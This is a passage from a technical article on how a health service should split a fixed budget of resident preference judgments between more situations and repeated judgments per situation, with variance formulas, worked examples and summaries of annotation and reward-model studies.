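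The references might predict better than the source model on average but improve on it only where residents already agree with city people. The service should therefore check separately whether residents' answers are closer to the references' prediction in the situations where the two predictions differ most. If they are, it can add the gap between the two predictions as a feature in g(x) and fit its weight to the pilot answers. If residents contradict both predictions, only questions chosen without using the references will find more errors of that kind.

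## When more situations are worth more than repeated judgments

The pilot put each of its 40 situations to three residents so that the health service could check individual predictions. For the rest of the budget, the service has to choose between breadth, meaning many situations with few judgments on each, and depth, meaning fewer situations with more judgments on each. Breadth is better when the service wants an average over situations, for example to learn how well the source model fits the district overall, which of two models fits better, or how far to shift every pair in which only one reply recommends the clinic. To find out how residents divide on one particular pair, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends more raters per item.

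### The variance of an average

To measure overall fit, the service can record a 1 when a resident picks the reply the source model prefers and a 0 otherwise, then subtract the share of residents the model predicted would pick that reply. The average of these differences estimates the average discrepancy over the pool. An average of −0.08 would mean that residents choose the model's preferred reply eight percentage points less often than the model predicts.

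This average would change if the service repeated the exercise. Discrepancies vary across situations, so the result depends on which situations the service draws. Let σb² be the variance of the discrepancy across situations. Residents also answer the same situation differently, so the result depends on who answers. Let σw² be the variance of the answers within a situation, averaged over the pool.

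Suppose the service draws N situations at random and asks K residents about each. The average of the K answers on one situation has a variance of σb² + σw²/K, because asking more people evens out the differences between people but not the choice of situation. Averaging over N situations divides this by N:

variance of the average = σb²/N + σw²/(NK)

NK is the total number of judgments. If that total is fixed at 600, the second term is σw²/600 however the service divides the judgments among situations, and only more situations can reduce the first term. So if preparing situations takes no time or money, one judgment on each is best, whatever the two variances are.

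Suppose σb² is 0.04 and σw² is 0.21. Discrepancies then have a standard deviation of 20 points, and residents disagree about as much as if every pair split them 70 to 30. With one judgment on each of 600 situations, the variance is 0.25/600, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points. With five judgments on each of 120 situations, the standard error is 2.6 points. To reach 2.0 points with five judgments per situation, the service would need about 197 situations and 985 judgments.

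The formula treats all the answers as independent. This is only roughly true, because each resident gives ten answers and, as Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, raters have different biases.

### When situations cost something to prepare

Few of the 5,000 pairs in the district's pool are ready to show to residents. As in the pilot, each pair needs replies that really differ, a safety check by the local nurse and a record of its features. If the community speaks another language, the service also needs a translator for the prompt and both replies, and a local speaker should read the result. The service does this work once per situation, no matter how many residents judge it.

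A judgment can be quick. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes building a very large preference dataset, reports that annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. If the nurse takes eight minutes to check a pair and a resident takes two minutes to judge it, preparing the pair takes as long as four judgments.

Let cs be the cost of preparing a situation and cj the cost of a judgment. A budget of C then pays for C/(cs + K·cj) situations. Putting this number into the variance formula in place of N gives

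variance = (σb² + σw²/K)(cs + K·cj) / C

When multiplied out, the top line contains two terms that depend on K. One is K·σb²·cj, which grows with K because repeated judgments use up money that could have paid for new situations. The other is σw²·cs/K, which shrinks with K because more answers make better use of each prepared situation. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

best K = √((cs/cj) × (σw²/σb²))

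With the variances above, if preparing a situation uses as much of the budget as four judgments, the best K is √(4 × 5.25), or about 4.6. The table compares this case with free preparation. The total budget equals 600 judgments in both cases, but in the last two columns it must also cover preparation.

| Judgments per situation | Situations, free preparation | Standard error (points) | Situations, preparation costs four judgments | Standard error (points) |
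|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 2.0 | 120 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 300 | 2.2 | 100 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 200 | 2.3 | 85 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 120 | 2.6 | 66 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 60 | 3.2 | 42 | 3.8 |

With these variances, a second judgment on each situation is worthwhile once preparing a situation takes more than about 0.4 times the effort of collecting a judgment. This threshold is low because residents' answers on one pair vary much more than discrepancies vary between pairs. If the two variances were equal, preparation would have to take more than twice the effort of a judgment to justify a second one.

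The service can only estimate the variances roughly from its pilot, but choosing K from rough estimates loses little precision. If σb² were 0.08, the best K would be 3.2, and if it were 0.02, the best K would be 6.5. At the assumed variances, any K from three to seven gives a standard error of 3.5 or 3.6 points.

The formula for the best K applies only if one budget covers both kinds of work. In the district, the number of answers is fixed at 600, so saving an hour of the nurse's time doesn't produce more answers. If the nurse has time to check 200 pairs, the service should use all 200 and ask three residents about each, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points.

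*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) considers comparisons in which one reply is the best of several candidates. If human labels are the bottleneck, it recommends choosing from more candidates, so that each comparison teaches the model more. If a language model can supply labels cheaply, it recommends fewer candidates and more comparisons. Finding the best of eight candidates in a knockout tournament takes seven pairwise comparisons. The paper gives an upper limit of log₂ of the number of candidates, which would be three, but that is the number of rounds. If residents had to make these comparisons, the selection would use up the answers it was meant to save, so the service would do better to leave it to software or the nurse.

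### Choosing between two models

Suppose the service has a second candidate, perhaps the source model with a correction for clinic pairs, and wants to know which model better predicts the district's preferences. A common way to build a test set is to collect several labels per example and take a majority vote. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that this usually wastes labels.

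Their theorem concerns two binary classifiers, such as two preference models that each pick A or B for every pair. Every pair has a correct answer, here the reply that most of the district prefers, and each label is correct with a probability q above one half. The tester collects m labels on each of n pairs, takes the majority as the test answer, and chooses the model that matches more test answers. For a large enough label budget, the chance of choosing the better model is highest when m = 1.

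We can score each pair +1 if only the better model matches the test answer, −1 if only the worse model does, and 0 if the two models make the same prediction. The tester chooses correctly when the scores add up to more than zero. Taking a majority vote of three labels per pair corrects some wrong labels, which multiplies the average score by 1 + 2q(1 − q), or at most 1.5. Labeling three times as many pairs once each triples the expected total but increases its random variation only by a factor of √3. This helps as much as multiplying the average score by √3, or about 1.73, so the extra pairs help more at every value of q.

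This argument rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which puts a ceiling on the chance of a wrong choice but doesn't say how far below the ceiling the true chance lies. Dorner and Hardt therefore use Cramér's theorem, which gives the rate at which the chance shrinks as the test grows. If a pair scores +1 with probability x, −1 with probability y and 0 with probability z, each extra pair eventually multiplies the chance of a wrong choice by about

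2√(xy) + z

The proof shows that m pairs with one label each always reduce the chance by more than one pair with m labels.

Suppose the better model picks the district's majority reply on 80% of pairs and the worse model on 75%, their errors are independent, and 70% of residents are in the majority on every pair. Three judgments on one pair multiply the chance of choosing the worse model by 0.9988, while one judgment on each of three pairs multiplies it by 0.9983. This tiny difference builds up over the whole budget. With 600 judgments, the better model comes out ahead about 79% of the time if every judgment is on a different pair, 73% with three judgments on each of 200 pairs, and 71% with five on each of 120.

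The April 2026 revision of the paper still proves the theorem only for budgets that are "sufficiently large". In one worked case, with labels that are 75% accurate and models ten points apart, the proof guarantees that single labels beat three labels per example only once the budget reaches about 1,800 labels, three times the district's 600. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for any budget, but at 600 labels the support comes from computation rather than proof. They calculated the exact probabilities for almost five billion combinations of settings, with up to 1,001 examples. Where their assumptions held, single labels never did worse, apart from differences of about one in a trillion that they attribute to rounding.

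Dorner and Hardt assume that the tester builds the test set without knowing anything about the two models. But the service has both models and can run them on the whole pool before collecting any judgments. Pairs on which the models make the same prediction always score 0, so judgments on them are wasted if the only aim is to choose between the two. In this example, the models differ on 35% of pairs. If the service draws all 600 pairs from that 35%, its chance of finding the better model rises from 79% to about 91%.

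Ranking two models is easier than measuring either one's accuracy, and Dorner and Hardt list precise measurement as an exception to their advice. The model that picks the majority reply on 80% of pairs would match only 62% of single judgments in this example, because 30% of residents disagree with the majority on each pair. The other exceptions are costly unlabelled examples, which the formula for the best K accounts for, and data that break the theorem's assumptions.

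### When the minority is not mistaken

The theorem counts a minority answer as an error, but the 35% of district residents who prefer an appointment for the cough haven't made a mistake. Residents divide evenly on the question about telling the family, so it has no correct answer and the theorem's condition that q exceeds one half fails.

Dorner and Hardt also assume that labels are at least as accurate on pairs that only the better model gets right as on pairs that only the worse model gets right. This is plausible when wrong labels are slips, because examples that mislead a good model are often hard for people too. It is less plausible when the community is really divided. Suppose the correction fixes the prediction on 10% of pairs, where the district splits 65 to 35, but spoils it on another 5%, where 95% of residents agree. The corrected model now picks the majority reply on five percentage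 points more of the pairs. With single judgments, however, its expected lead is

0.10 × (0.65 − 0.35) − 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.05) = −0.015

The source model would score higher than the corrected model on this test, and collecting more judgments would make that result more certain. If the service instead took a majority vote of five residents per pair, the corrected model would lead by an expected 0.3 points. With eleven residents per pair, it would lead by an expected 2 points.

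Yet the single judgments aren't misleading if the service cares about individual residents. A resident picked at random is more likely to agree with the source model than with the correction, because the correction fixes errors on pairs with small majorities but introduces errors on near-unanimous ones. Averaged over all pairs, it gains three points of agreement and loses four and a half. If the service wants to agree with as many residents as possible, it can use every answer as given, without the assumption about label accuracy, and the variance formula favours one judgment per pair. It may need several judgments per pair if it instead wants to get as many majorities right as possible.

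A further assumption is that label accuracy doesn't vary much more among the pairs that only the worse model gets right. This can also fail, for instance if labelers are nearly unanimous on some of those pairs and closely divided on others. But a broken assumption doesn't always reverse the result. When labels were less accurate on the better model's pairs, single labels still did better in two thirds of the settings Dorner and Hardt calculated. They advise collecting several labels on a small sample before fixing the design, to see where the disagreement comes from. The pilot's three answers per situation can be used for this.

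### A test with professional translators

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used real ratings to compare rating more documents with collecting more ratings per document. Professional translators marked the errors in machine translations of 181 documents, from 15 systems for English to German and 13 for English to Chinese. Three translators rated each document, so Riley and colleagues could simulate many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings.

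One paper measured how often a repeated study would support the original. A pair of studies counted as stable only if every significant difference between systems in one study went in the same direction in the other. In both languages, studies with one rating per item on n documents were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per item on n/2 documents.

The raters' agreement helps explain this. On a single document, two raters often ranked the systems differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents they shared, the correlations were 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese. Much of their disagreement evidently averaged out across documents, so a second rating of the same document was worth less than a rating of a new one.

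In the German data, having the same rater score every system's translation of a document also roughly doubled stability, compared with assigning translations to raters without that restriction. The health service gets this benefit automatically, because one resident's choice between two replies tests both preference models at once.

The raters were experts who knew the task well, and Riley and colleagues warn that the advice may not apply to non-experts. They compared only one rating per item with two, and they looked at rankings rather than at the quality of any one system. A stable ranking could also be consistently wrong. Residents judging health advice may well differ more from one another than translators counting errors, but if preparation is free, the variance formula favours more situations over repeated judgments however much the residents differ.

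### Training on single or repeated judgments

The same arithmetic applies to a general correction. Earlier, 30 judgments on ten clinic pairs gave an estimated shift in the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.4, assuming that the shift is the same on every pair. If it varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error rises to about 0.49. One judgment on each of 30 pairs would reduce it to about 0.41. The wider sample would also include more kinds of clinic pair, which would help show where the shift stops applying.

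For training in general, the older evidence is mixed. In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) asked whether to spend the next dollar on relabelling an old example or labelling a new one. Their answer depends mainly on how flexible the model is. Suppose a program must learn from labelled examples that people over 65 count as senior citizens. If it can only choose a single age threshold, a few wrong labels hardly move it, and new examples near 65 help to place it. If it can divide the ages into any number of groups, it will fit the wrong labels too, so relabelling old examples becomes more valuable.

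In simulations with 500 labels, 50 features and workers who were right 75% of the time, logistic regression did best with one label per example, while decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers did better with repeated labels. On 12 real datasets with simulated workers who were right 55% of the time, repeated labels helped logistic regression on the five datasets with 100 or more features but not on the other seven.

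The better choice also depended on the size of the budget. For a decision tree trained on labels from workers who were 75% accurate, repeated labels worked better until the budget reached about 60,000, after which single labels worked better. A flexible model needs many examples to distinguish wrong labels from real patterns.

A correction with only a few weights resembles the single threshold, so 600 different situations should suit it. Retraining the whole source model on 600 judgments is closer to the flexible case, but the decision-tree findings may not carry over to it. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study by Chen, Yu and Bowman in which single labels on more examples worked better for fine-tuning language models. Lin and colleagues also drew their examples at random and warn that active learning could change the results drastically. If a selection rule has picked out especially useful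 pairs, a second answer on one of them may help more than a first answer on an ordinary pair.

Kadasi and Singh (2023), in *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process*, varied the number of labels per example from 1 to 100. They used three sets of about 1,500 language-inference examples, in which people judge how one sentence relates to another, and drew the labels from stored answers. On one set, the RoBERTa model's accuracy rose from 64.7% with one label per example to 75.0% with 100. On another, BERT's accuracy peaked at three labels. Because the number of examples stayed the same, 100 labels per example cost a hundred times as much as one. The experiment doesn't show whether spending the same budget on new examples would have helped more. The number of labels per test example also rose with the number per training example, so part of RoBERTa's improvement may reflect cleaner test answers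 rather than better training.

If the service already has several answers on a pair, as it does from the pilot, it should usually enter each one separately rather than only the majority answer. Dorner and Hardt cite studies in which separate labels improved training when disagreement was common, although majority votes were safer when the model had the wrong form.

Preference datasets now typically have one judgment per comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) imitated this by randomly keeping one of the four judgments on each comparison in its dataset. The fact that this practice is common doesn't show that it is best. There seems to be no published experiment that compares training a preference model for a new community on judgments spread over many comparisons with training it on the same number of judgments repeated on fewer comparisons.

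The closest recent evidence comes from related tasks. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted the emotion labels a panel would give, using three collections of conversations that several people had labelled. In a simulation on held-out data, spreading the labels evenly over items did better than concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 budget settings, and the difference was significant at 14. A second extra label on the same item still helped, but it improved predictions by only 32% to 38% as much as the first. The paper presents these as findings about its own datasets, not as a general rule.

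*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) reports a similar pattern for search engines. For a fixed total number of labels, the top results were best when every query had one labelled passage and got worse when fewer queries had two, three or four each. The comparison with the district is loose because each extra label marked a different relevant passage and a language model supplied the labels.

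Adding more pairs helps only if the model can learn something from them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. After people and language models curated the data, 290,000 pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. The health service could easily find a different pair in its pool for each of 600 judgments, but fewer, well-prepared pairs might be more informative about the district.

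## When repeated judgments on one situation are needed

With one judgment on each of 600 situations, the health service can estimate how well its model fits the district on average, but not whether residents agree with one another. Suppose that in one district, on every pair, 75% of residents choose the source model's preferred reply. In a second district, all residents choose it on half the pairs and split evenly on the rest. With one judgment per pair, about 75% of the answers favor the model's preferred reply in both districts. If two residents judge each of 300 pairs instead, they disagree on about 112 pairs in the first district and about 75 in the second.

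The service needs several answers on the same situation to know the difference, which matters if it wants the assistant to handle contested situations differently, for example by asking how far someone lives from the clinic before recommending a visit. It also needs several answers if it wants to protect a small group whose view an average would hide, or to be sure of a reply that the assistant will send hundreds of times each winter.

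### What a precise split costs

Suppose a share μ of the district prefers reply A, and the service asks K residents chosen at random. The share it observes will fall within a margin h of μ about 95% of the time if

K = 1.96² × μ(1 − μ) / h²

| True split | Within 20 points | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 24 | 96 | 384 |
| 70/30 | 20 | 81 | 323 |
| 90/10 | 9 | 35 | 138 |

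Estimating an even split to within ten points takes 96 judgments, so a budget of 600 is enough for about six of the 5,000 situations. The district can't reach that precision because only sixty residents are taking part. If all sixty judge the same pair, the margin of error is about 13 points, and ten such pairs use up the whole budget.

Finding out which reply most people prefer takes fewer answers, unless the split is close. In the cough example, 65% of the district prefers reply B. A majority of eleven answers will favour B 85% of the time, and it takes about 29 answers to raise that to 95%.

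Small minorities are easy to miss altogether. If 10% of residents hold a view, five answers have a 41% chance of including at least one from that group, and ten answers have a 65% chance. Reaching 95% takes 29 answers, and even then a single dissenting answer could reflect either a real minority view or a misread question.

### Contested or nearly unanimous?

Often the service only needs to separate situations that divide the district from those that don't. A few judgments per situation help a lot with this, as the chances of each result from five judgments show.

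| Result of five judgments | True split 50/50 | True split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 6% | 59% |
| Four against one | 31% | 33% |
| Three against two | 63% | 8% |

Suppose a quarter of the situations in the pool are contested, with residents evenly divided, and residents split 90 to 10 on the rest. If five residents judge each situation, only 3% of those with five matching answers will be contested, compared with 72% of those with a three-to-two result. A four-to-one result is almost equally likely for both kinds of situation, so the chance that the situation is contested stays at about a quarter. Situations that split 70 to 30 are harder to classify, since five residents will all agree on them 17% of the time.

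Three judgments per situation, as in the pilot, give noticeably weaker evidence. Even when the community is evenly divided, three residents chosen at random will all agree a quarter of the time, so a unanimous pilot result doesn't show much about whether the community agrees.

### Studies that favour depth

Several studies recommend far more judgments per item than the one that Dorner and Hardt's theorem favours. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) asked how large a test set must be to show reliably that one model is better than another. Their main examples were 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity and 3,057 tweets rated for offensiveness, with five raters per item. They fitted probability distributions to the ratings and used these to simulate much larger test sets. They also simulated two models, one that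 responded just as the human raters did and a slightly distorted copy of it.

Homan and colleagues first compared models by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response and the raters' mean response. For the same total number of responses, their simulated tests were more sensitive with fewer items and more responses per item, up to 100 per item. With 1,000 items, a significant result by this measure took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 judgments. But when they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the raters, more items with fewer responses each worked better.

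The choice of measure matters because absolute error can favor the wrong model when each situation has only one answer. Suppose 70% of residents prefer A, and one model correctly predicts 0.7 while another predicts 0.9. Measured against one resident's answer, coded as 1 or 0, the average absolute error is 0.42 for the correct model and 0.34 for the overconfident one. A test with one judgment per situation would therefore choose the overconfident model, and adding more situations of this kind would only make that mistake more certain. Measured against the average of five answers, the errors are 0.17 for the correct model and 0.23 for the overconfident one, so the test would choose the correct model. Squared error avoids the problem even with single answers, because disagreement among residents adds the same amount to both models' scores on average.

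Dorner and Hardt's theorem covers only how often each model picks the majority's reply, not either kind of error, and it assumes that each model gives one fixed answer per item. In the simulations, the models' responses also varied at random, and each model gave as many responses per item as the raters did. Collecting more responses per item therefore averaged out the models' randomness as well as the raters'. A preference model assigns a fixed probability to each pair, so the health service would get only part of that benefit.

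Pandita and colleagues extended the simulations by tracking individual raters, where earlier work had treated every answer as if it came from a new person. They used DICES, in which 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations, and the toxicity comments, which raters had judged in batches of 20. In each run they scrambled some of the weaker model's responses, then looked for the smallest budget that gave a significant result and the best number of judgments per item at that budget. The table shows some results with 30% of the responses scrambled.

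| Data and measure | Best K, raters not tracked | Best K, raters tracked |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 40 | 100 |
| DICES, Jensen-Shannon distance | 40 | 100 |
| DICES, accuracy | 40 | 40 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 9 | 20 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 1 | 1 |

Jensen-Shannon distance, like mean absolute error here, compares whole distributions of answers. On DICES, only these two of the eight measures showed the rise in K from 40 to 100, the largest value tested. The budget in both cases was 1,000 judgments, so a K of 100 left only ten conversations in the test. On the toxicity comments, one judgment per item remained best for accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), all of which depend on the majority answer. However, tracking the raters raised the budget needed for accuracy there from 500 judgments to 2,500.

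The DICES result for accuracy looks harder to reconcile with the theorem. A likely reason is that the simulation also took a majority vote of each model's own responses, so a larger K made the models' answers more consistent.

Tracking raters on DICES also changed the meaning of K to the size of the whole panel, because the same K people judged every conversation in the simulated test. Any unusually strict raters were strict on every conversation, so only adding people, not conversations, could dilute their influence. The health service will hear from all sixty residents whether it collects one judgment per situation or five, so this argument for repeated judgments mostly doesn't apply to it.

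How much a model can learn from repeated judgments also depends on the measure. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs for which 100 people each said whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained a model on the answers of 3 to 100 people per pair and tested it on new pairs. The table shows the share of the improvement reached with each number of people, where 0% is training on the majority label alone and 100% is training on all 100 answers.

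| Answers per item | Matching the split | Telling which items divide people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three answers per item gave most of the gain in matching the split, because that depends largely on the share of the most popular answer. Identifying which items divide people took 20 to 50 answers per item. An exploratory repeat on 990 conversations rated for safety found a similar gap. Three raters gave 90% of the gain in matching the split, but only 62% of the gain in identifying divisive items. The number of training items stayed the same throughout, so using 20 answers per item required almost seven times as many answers as using three. Kohli notes that the experiment therefore doesn't show how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more answers per item.

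### Adding judgments where they are needed

If every situation gets the same number of judgments, many go to situations where the first few residents already agree. The service can instead start with one or two judgments per situation and add more where the answers conflict.

Suppose again that a quarter of the situations in the pool divide residents evenly and the rest split them 90 to 10. With the 480 judgments left after the pilot, the service could ask five residents about each of 96 situations. About 15 of the evenly divided ones would show a three-to-two split. Alternatively, it could ask two residents about each of 170 situations, and three more wherever those two disagree, which would happen on about 44. This would use about 472 judgments and reveal about 16 evenly divided situations by the same test, with no noticeable rise in false alarms. It would also cover 74 more situations.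 However, the first two residents would happen to agree on about 21 evenly divided situations, so the service would miss them.

Annotation projects already work this way. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), people marked which meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "crane", appeared in a generated image. Three annotators first labeled each image. If fewer than 70% gave exactly the same answer, the project added annotators, up to nine in total, and relaxed the threshold to 60% for the last two. The 104,450 images took 438,667 assignments, or about 4.2 each, less than half of what nine annotators per image would have required. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that passes disputed items to annotators who haven't yet seen them, and repeats this until agreement is high enough.

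Both projects aimed at agreement, and in the image project 9,496 images never reached it and went into the data as "not aggregated". In the district, the service would most want to know about the equivalent situations. *ActiveLab* (2023) has a similar limitation. It scores labelled and unlabelled examples together, so it can compare the value of another label on an old example with that of a first label on a new one. The service faces the same choice, but the method estimates a single consensus label for each example, and the question about telling the family has no consensus answer.

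So the stopping rule should depend on what the assistant will do with the result. If the assistant will send everyone the same reply, the service can stop collecting judgments when one reply is far enough ahead. The table shows the results of stopping at a lead of three.

| True split | Average number of judgments | Chance that the leading reply is the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 3.7 | 99.9% |
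| 80/20 | 4.8 | 98% |
| 65/35 | 7.3 | 86% |
| 50/50 | 9.0 | no majority |

If the service collected the same number of judgments on every situation, it would need about twelve on each, including the easy ones, to be right 86% of the time on a 65/35 split.

A lead of three doesn't show that residents agree. Even when they are evenly divided, one reply will get three ahead within nine judgments 68% of the time. Stopping at a lead also exaggerates the split. In the cough situation, where 65% prefer B, B's share of the answers at the moment of stopping would average 72%. The service can avoid most of this exaggeration by fitting the model to individual answers rather than to each situation's share.

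If the assistant can also offer both options, the service might send a single reply only when at least 75% of residents prefer it. An evenly divided situation can then be settled too, because twenty answers would split ten to ten only about 1% of the time if 75% of residents preferred one particular reply. Splits close to 75/25 take the most judgments to settle, but a wrong decision also does the least harm there.

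The service could try to predict which situations will divide people before it asks anyone. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) tried this in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, using three collections of text rated for offensiveness, hate speech and toxicity. They trained small networks to predict from the text alone how much an item's ratings would vary. The rank correlation between predicted and actual variation was about 0.3 for toxicity, 0.34 to 0.39 for offensiveness and 0.42 to 0.45 for hate speech. The correlations may be low partly because most items had only four or five ratings, too few to measure their variation precisely. The hate speech items had about eleven each.

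A correlation of 0.4 is modest but usable. If predicted and actual division both followed bell curves, about 43% of the situations in the top quarter for predicted division would also be in the top quarter for actual division, compared with 25% of a random draw. But the networks did worst on the most polarised items. On a scale where 1 means that half the raters chose each extreme, they predicted about 0.4 for items whose actual score was close to 1. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such items were rare in training, that a few odd ratings can make an item look polarised, and that some division comes from people's beliefs and experience, which the text doesn't contain. They recommend assigning more annotators to items likely to divide people. The district could do this for some of its second-round judgments, but it would have to borrow a predictor trained on thousands of ratings from elsewhere,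 and that predictor couldn't account for the ninety-minute drive, which the wording of a cough question doesn't mention.

### Borrowing answers from similar situations

A model that pools similar situations can replace some repeated judgments. Shrinkage treated the source model's prediction as m imaginary judgments, and a prediction that already includes local corrections can be treated the same way. If that prediction counts as 20 judgments, estimating an even split to within ten percentage points takes about 76 real answers instead of 96. The prediction helps only a little when the service needs a precise estimate, but it helps a lot when the service would otherwise ask only five people.

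Kohli's results give a rough idea of what pooling can achieve. Kohli measured how divided people were on each item by the entropy of their answers. Entropy calculated from only three people's answers had a correlation of 0.44 with entropy calculated from all 100. A model trained on three answers per item reached 0.57 on sentence pairs it had never seen, so its predictions were apparently better for spotting division than asking three people. With ten answers per item, the direct measure reached 0.74 and the model 0.61, so asking ten people was better than using the model. Training the model also took more than 6,500 answers, about eleven times the district's budget, and it had already learned the task from other data.

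Pooling judgments across situations fails for exceptions that the model's features don't capture. If residents agree about most choices between the clinic and a phone call but divide sharply when the patient is a baby, a model with no feature for age will predict agreement about babies too. Asking residents directly about babies would correct this prediction, so the service should reserve some repeated judgments for important situations, whatever the model predicts.

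Panels of language models are another possible substitute, but a weak one. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 language models label items from three ChaosNLI tasks and compared the spread of their labels with the human answers. The panel came as close to the human split as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human answers per item would. They extrapolate that adding more judges of the same kind would raise this to 4.0 at most, because the models tend to make the same errors. Getting the equivalent of three human answers on each of 5,000 situations without more human labelling would still be useful if the panel matched the district's answers as closely as it matched those of the ChaosNLI annotators, which the pilot can test.

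### How a preference model learns from split answers

Recording only the majority answer for each pair discards the information a model needs to learn how much people disagree. Softening every prediction by the same amount doesn't restore that information. When Kohli tried five strengths of softening with majority-vote labels, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49. Training on the full split of votes raised it to 0.64.

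*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) builds a preference model that aims to reproduce the split in people's preferences. The model uses several weighted reward functions, each of which votes for the reply it scores higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if the weighted vote on each pair matches the share of people who prefer each reply. For the cough, three functions with weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 would match the district if the first two voted for B and the third for A, giving B 65% of the vote.

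In principle, a few preference functions are enough. If the service knew the complete preferences of k residents chosen at random, their vote on any pair would estimate the community's split with an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 residents, the typical error would be at most ten percentage points on every pair in the pool. But nobody observes complete preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of functions is computationally intractable in general, even when the true shares are known.

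Their practical method builds the set one function at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the observed shares.
2. Subtract its votes from those shares to find the remaining error on each pair.
3. Train another reward model on the remaining error.
4. Adjust all the weights, and repeat until the error on held-out data stops falling.

The method doesn't need many answers per pair. Asking only a few people adds the same amount to the expected squared error of every set of functions, so the best set is still the best. The guarantee that results will carry over to new pairs improves with the number of pairs. The theory therefore supports collecting a few answers on each of many pairs to learn a model of division, even though measuring division on one particular pair requires many answers.

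Halpern and colleagues tested the method on four datasets that averaged 3.5 to 10 annotations per pair. The preferences came from models in one dataset and from people in the other three. On held-out prompts, two to four functions were enough to match the observed shares better than any single function that always votes for one reply. This is a weak baseline, because such a function is always wrong about the 35% who prefer an appointment for the cough, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 0.65 for B exactly. Several functions become useful when the assistant acts on the scores. With one score per reply, the assistant always chooses the phone call, but with several functions it can offer both replies or vary its answer in proportion to the weights.

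The smallest of the four datasets had 3,217 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform with 600 judgments. Halpern and colleagues also caution that matching the population may be the wrong aim on highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer is often safer. Because their method doesn't use annotators' identities, it can't show whether the same people are in the minority each time. For the cough and the video call, the health service could check this by looking at which residents gave which answers.

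## Choosing who answers as well as what is asked

The health service could save some work by recruiting twelve residents and asking each for fifty judgments, instead of recruiting sixty and asking each for ten. But a fiftieth answer from one person usually reveals less about the district than a first answer from someone new, because a resident who hates the drive to the clinic, for example, will tend to reject the clinic reply whenever it comes up.

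### Adding people to the variance formula

The earlier formula for the variance of an average treated all answers as independent and put the variance within a situation, σw², at 0.21. Part of this variance comes from lasting differences between people. Let σr² be the variance between residents in how often they side with the source model, and let σe² be the rest of σw². If R residents chosen at random share the judgments equally, then

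variance of the average = σb²/N + σr²/R + σe²/(NK)

Suppose σr² is 0.02 and σe² is 0.19. The standard deviation between residents is then 14 percentage points, so one might pick the source model's preferred reply 61% of the time and another 89%. The table assumes one judgment on each of 600 situations and keeps σb² at 0.04. Its last column shows how many answers, each from a different person, would give the same precision.

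| Residents | Judgments each | Standard error (points) | Equivalent answers from different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 4.5 | 122 |
| 60 | 10 | 2.7 | 349 |
| 600 | 1 | 2.0 | 600 |

More answers from the same twelve people would hardly help. Even with unlimited judgments on unlimited situations, the standard error would still be √(0.02/12), or 4.1 points. With sixty people, this minimum would be 1.8 points.

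The new term contains neither N nor K, so it doesn't change the earlier advice on breadth and depth. It does raise the question of how many judgments to ask of each person. If recruiting a resident costs cr and a judgment costs cj, the reasoning that gave the best K also gives

best number per resident = √((cr/cj) × (σb² + σe²)/σr²)

This assumes one judgment per situation. If finding a resident and explaining the task takes as much effort as ten judgments, the best number of judgments per resident is √(10 × 11.5), or about eleven, close to the ten the service has planned. If recruiting takes no effort, each resident should answer only once.

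The pilot can't measure σr² well. Two answers from each of sixty residents give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the value assumed here. With all 600 judgments, the standard error falls to about 0.008.

### The same limit when training a reward model

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a similar result about reward models. They consider m raters drawn at random from a population, each of whom judges n pairs. For a given model, the average loss on these judgments differs from its average loss over the whole population by some unknown gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no more than

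(1/(3m)) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

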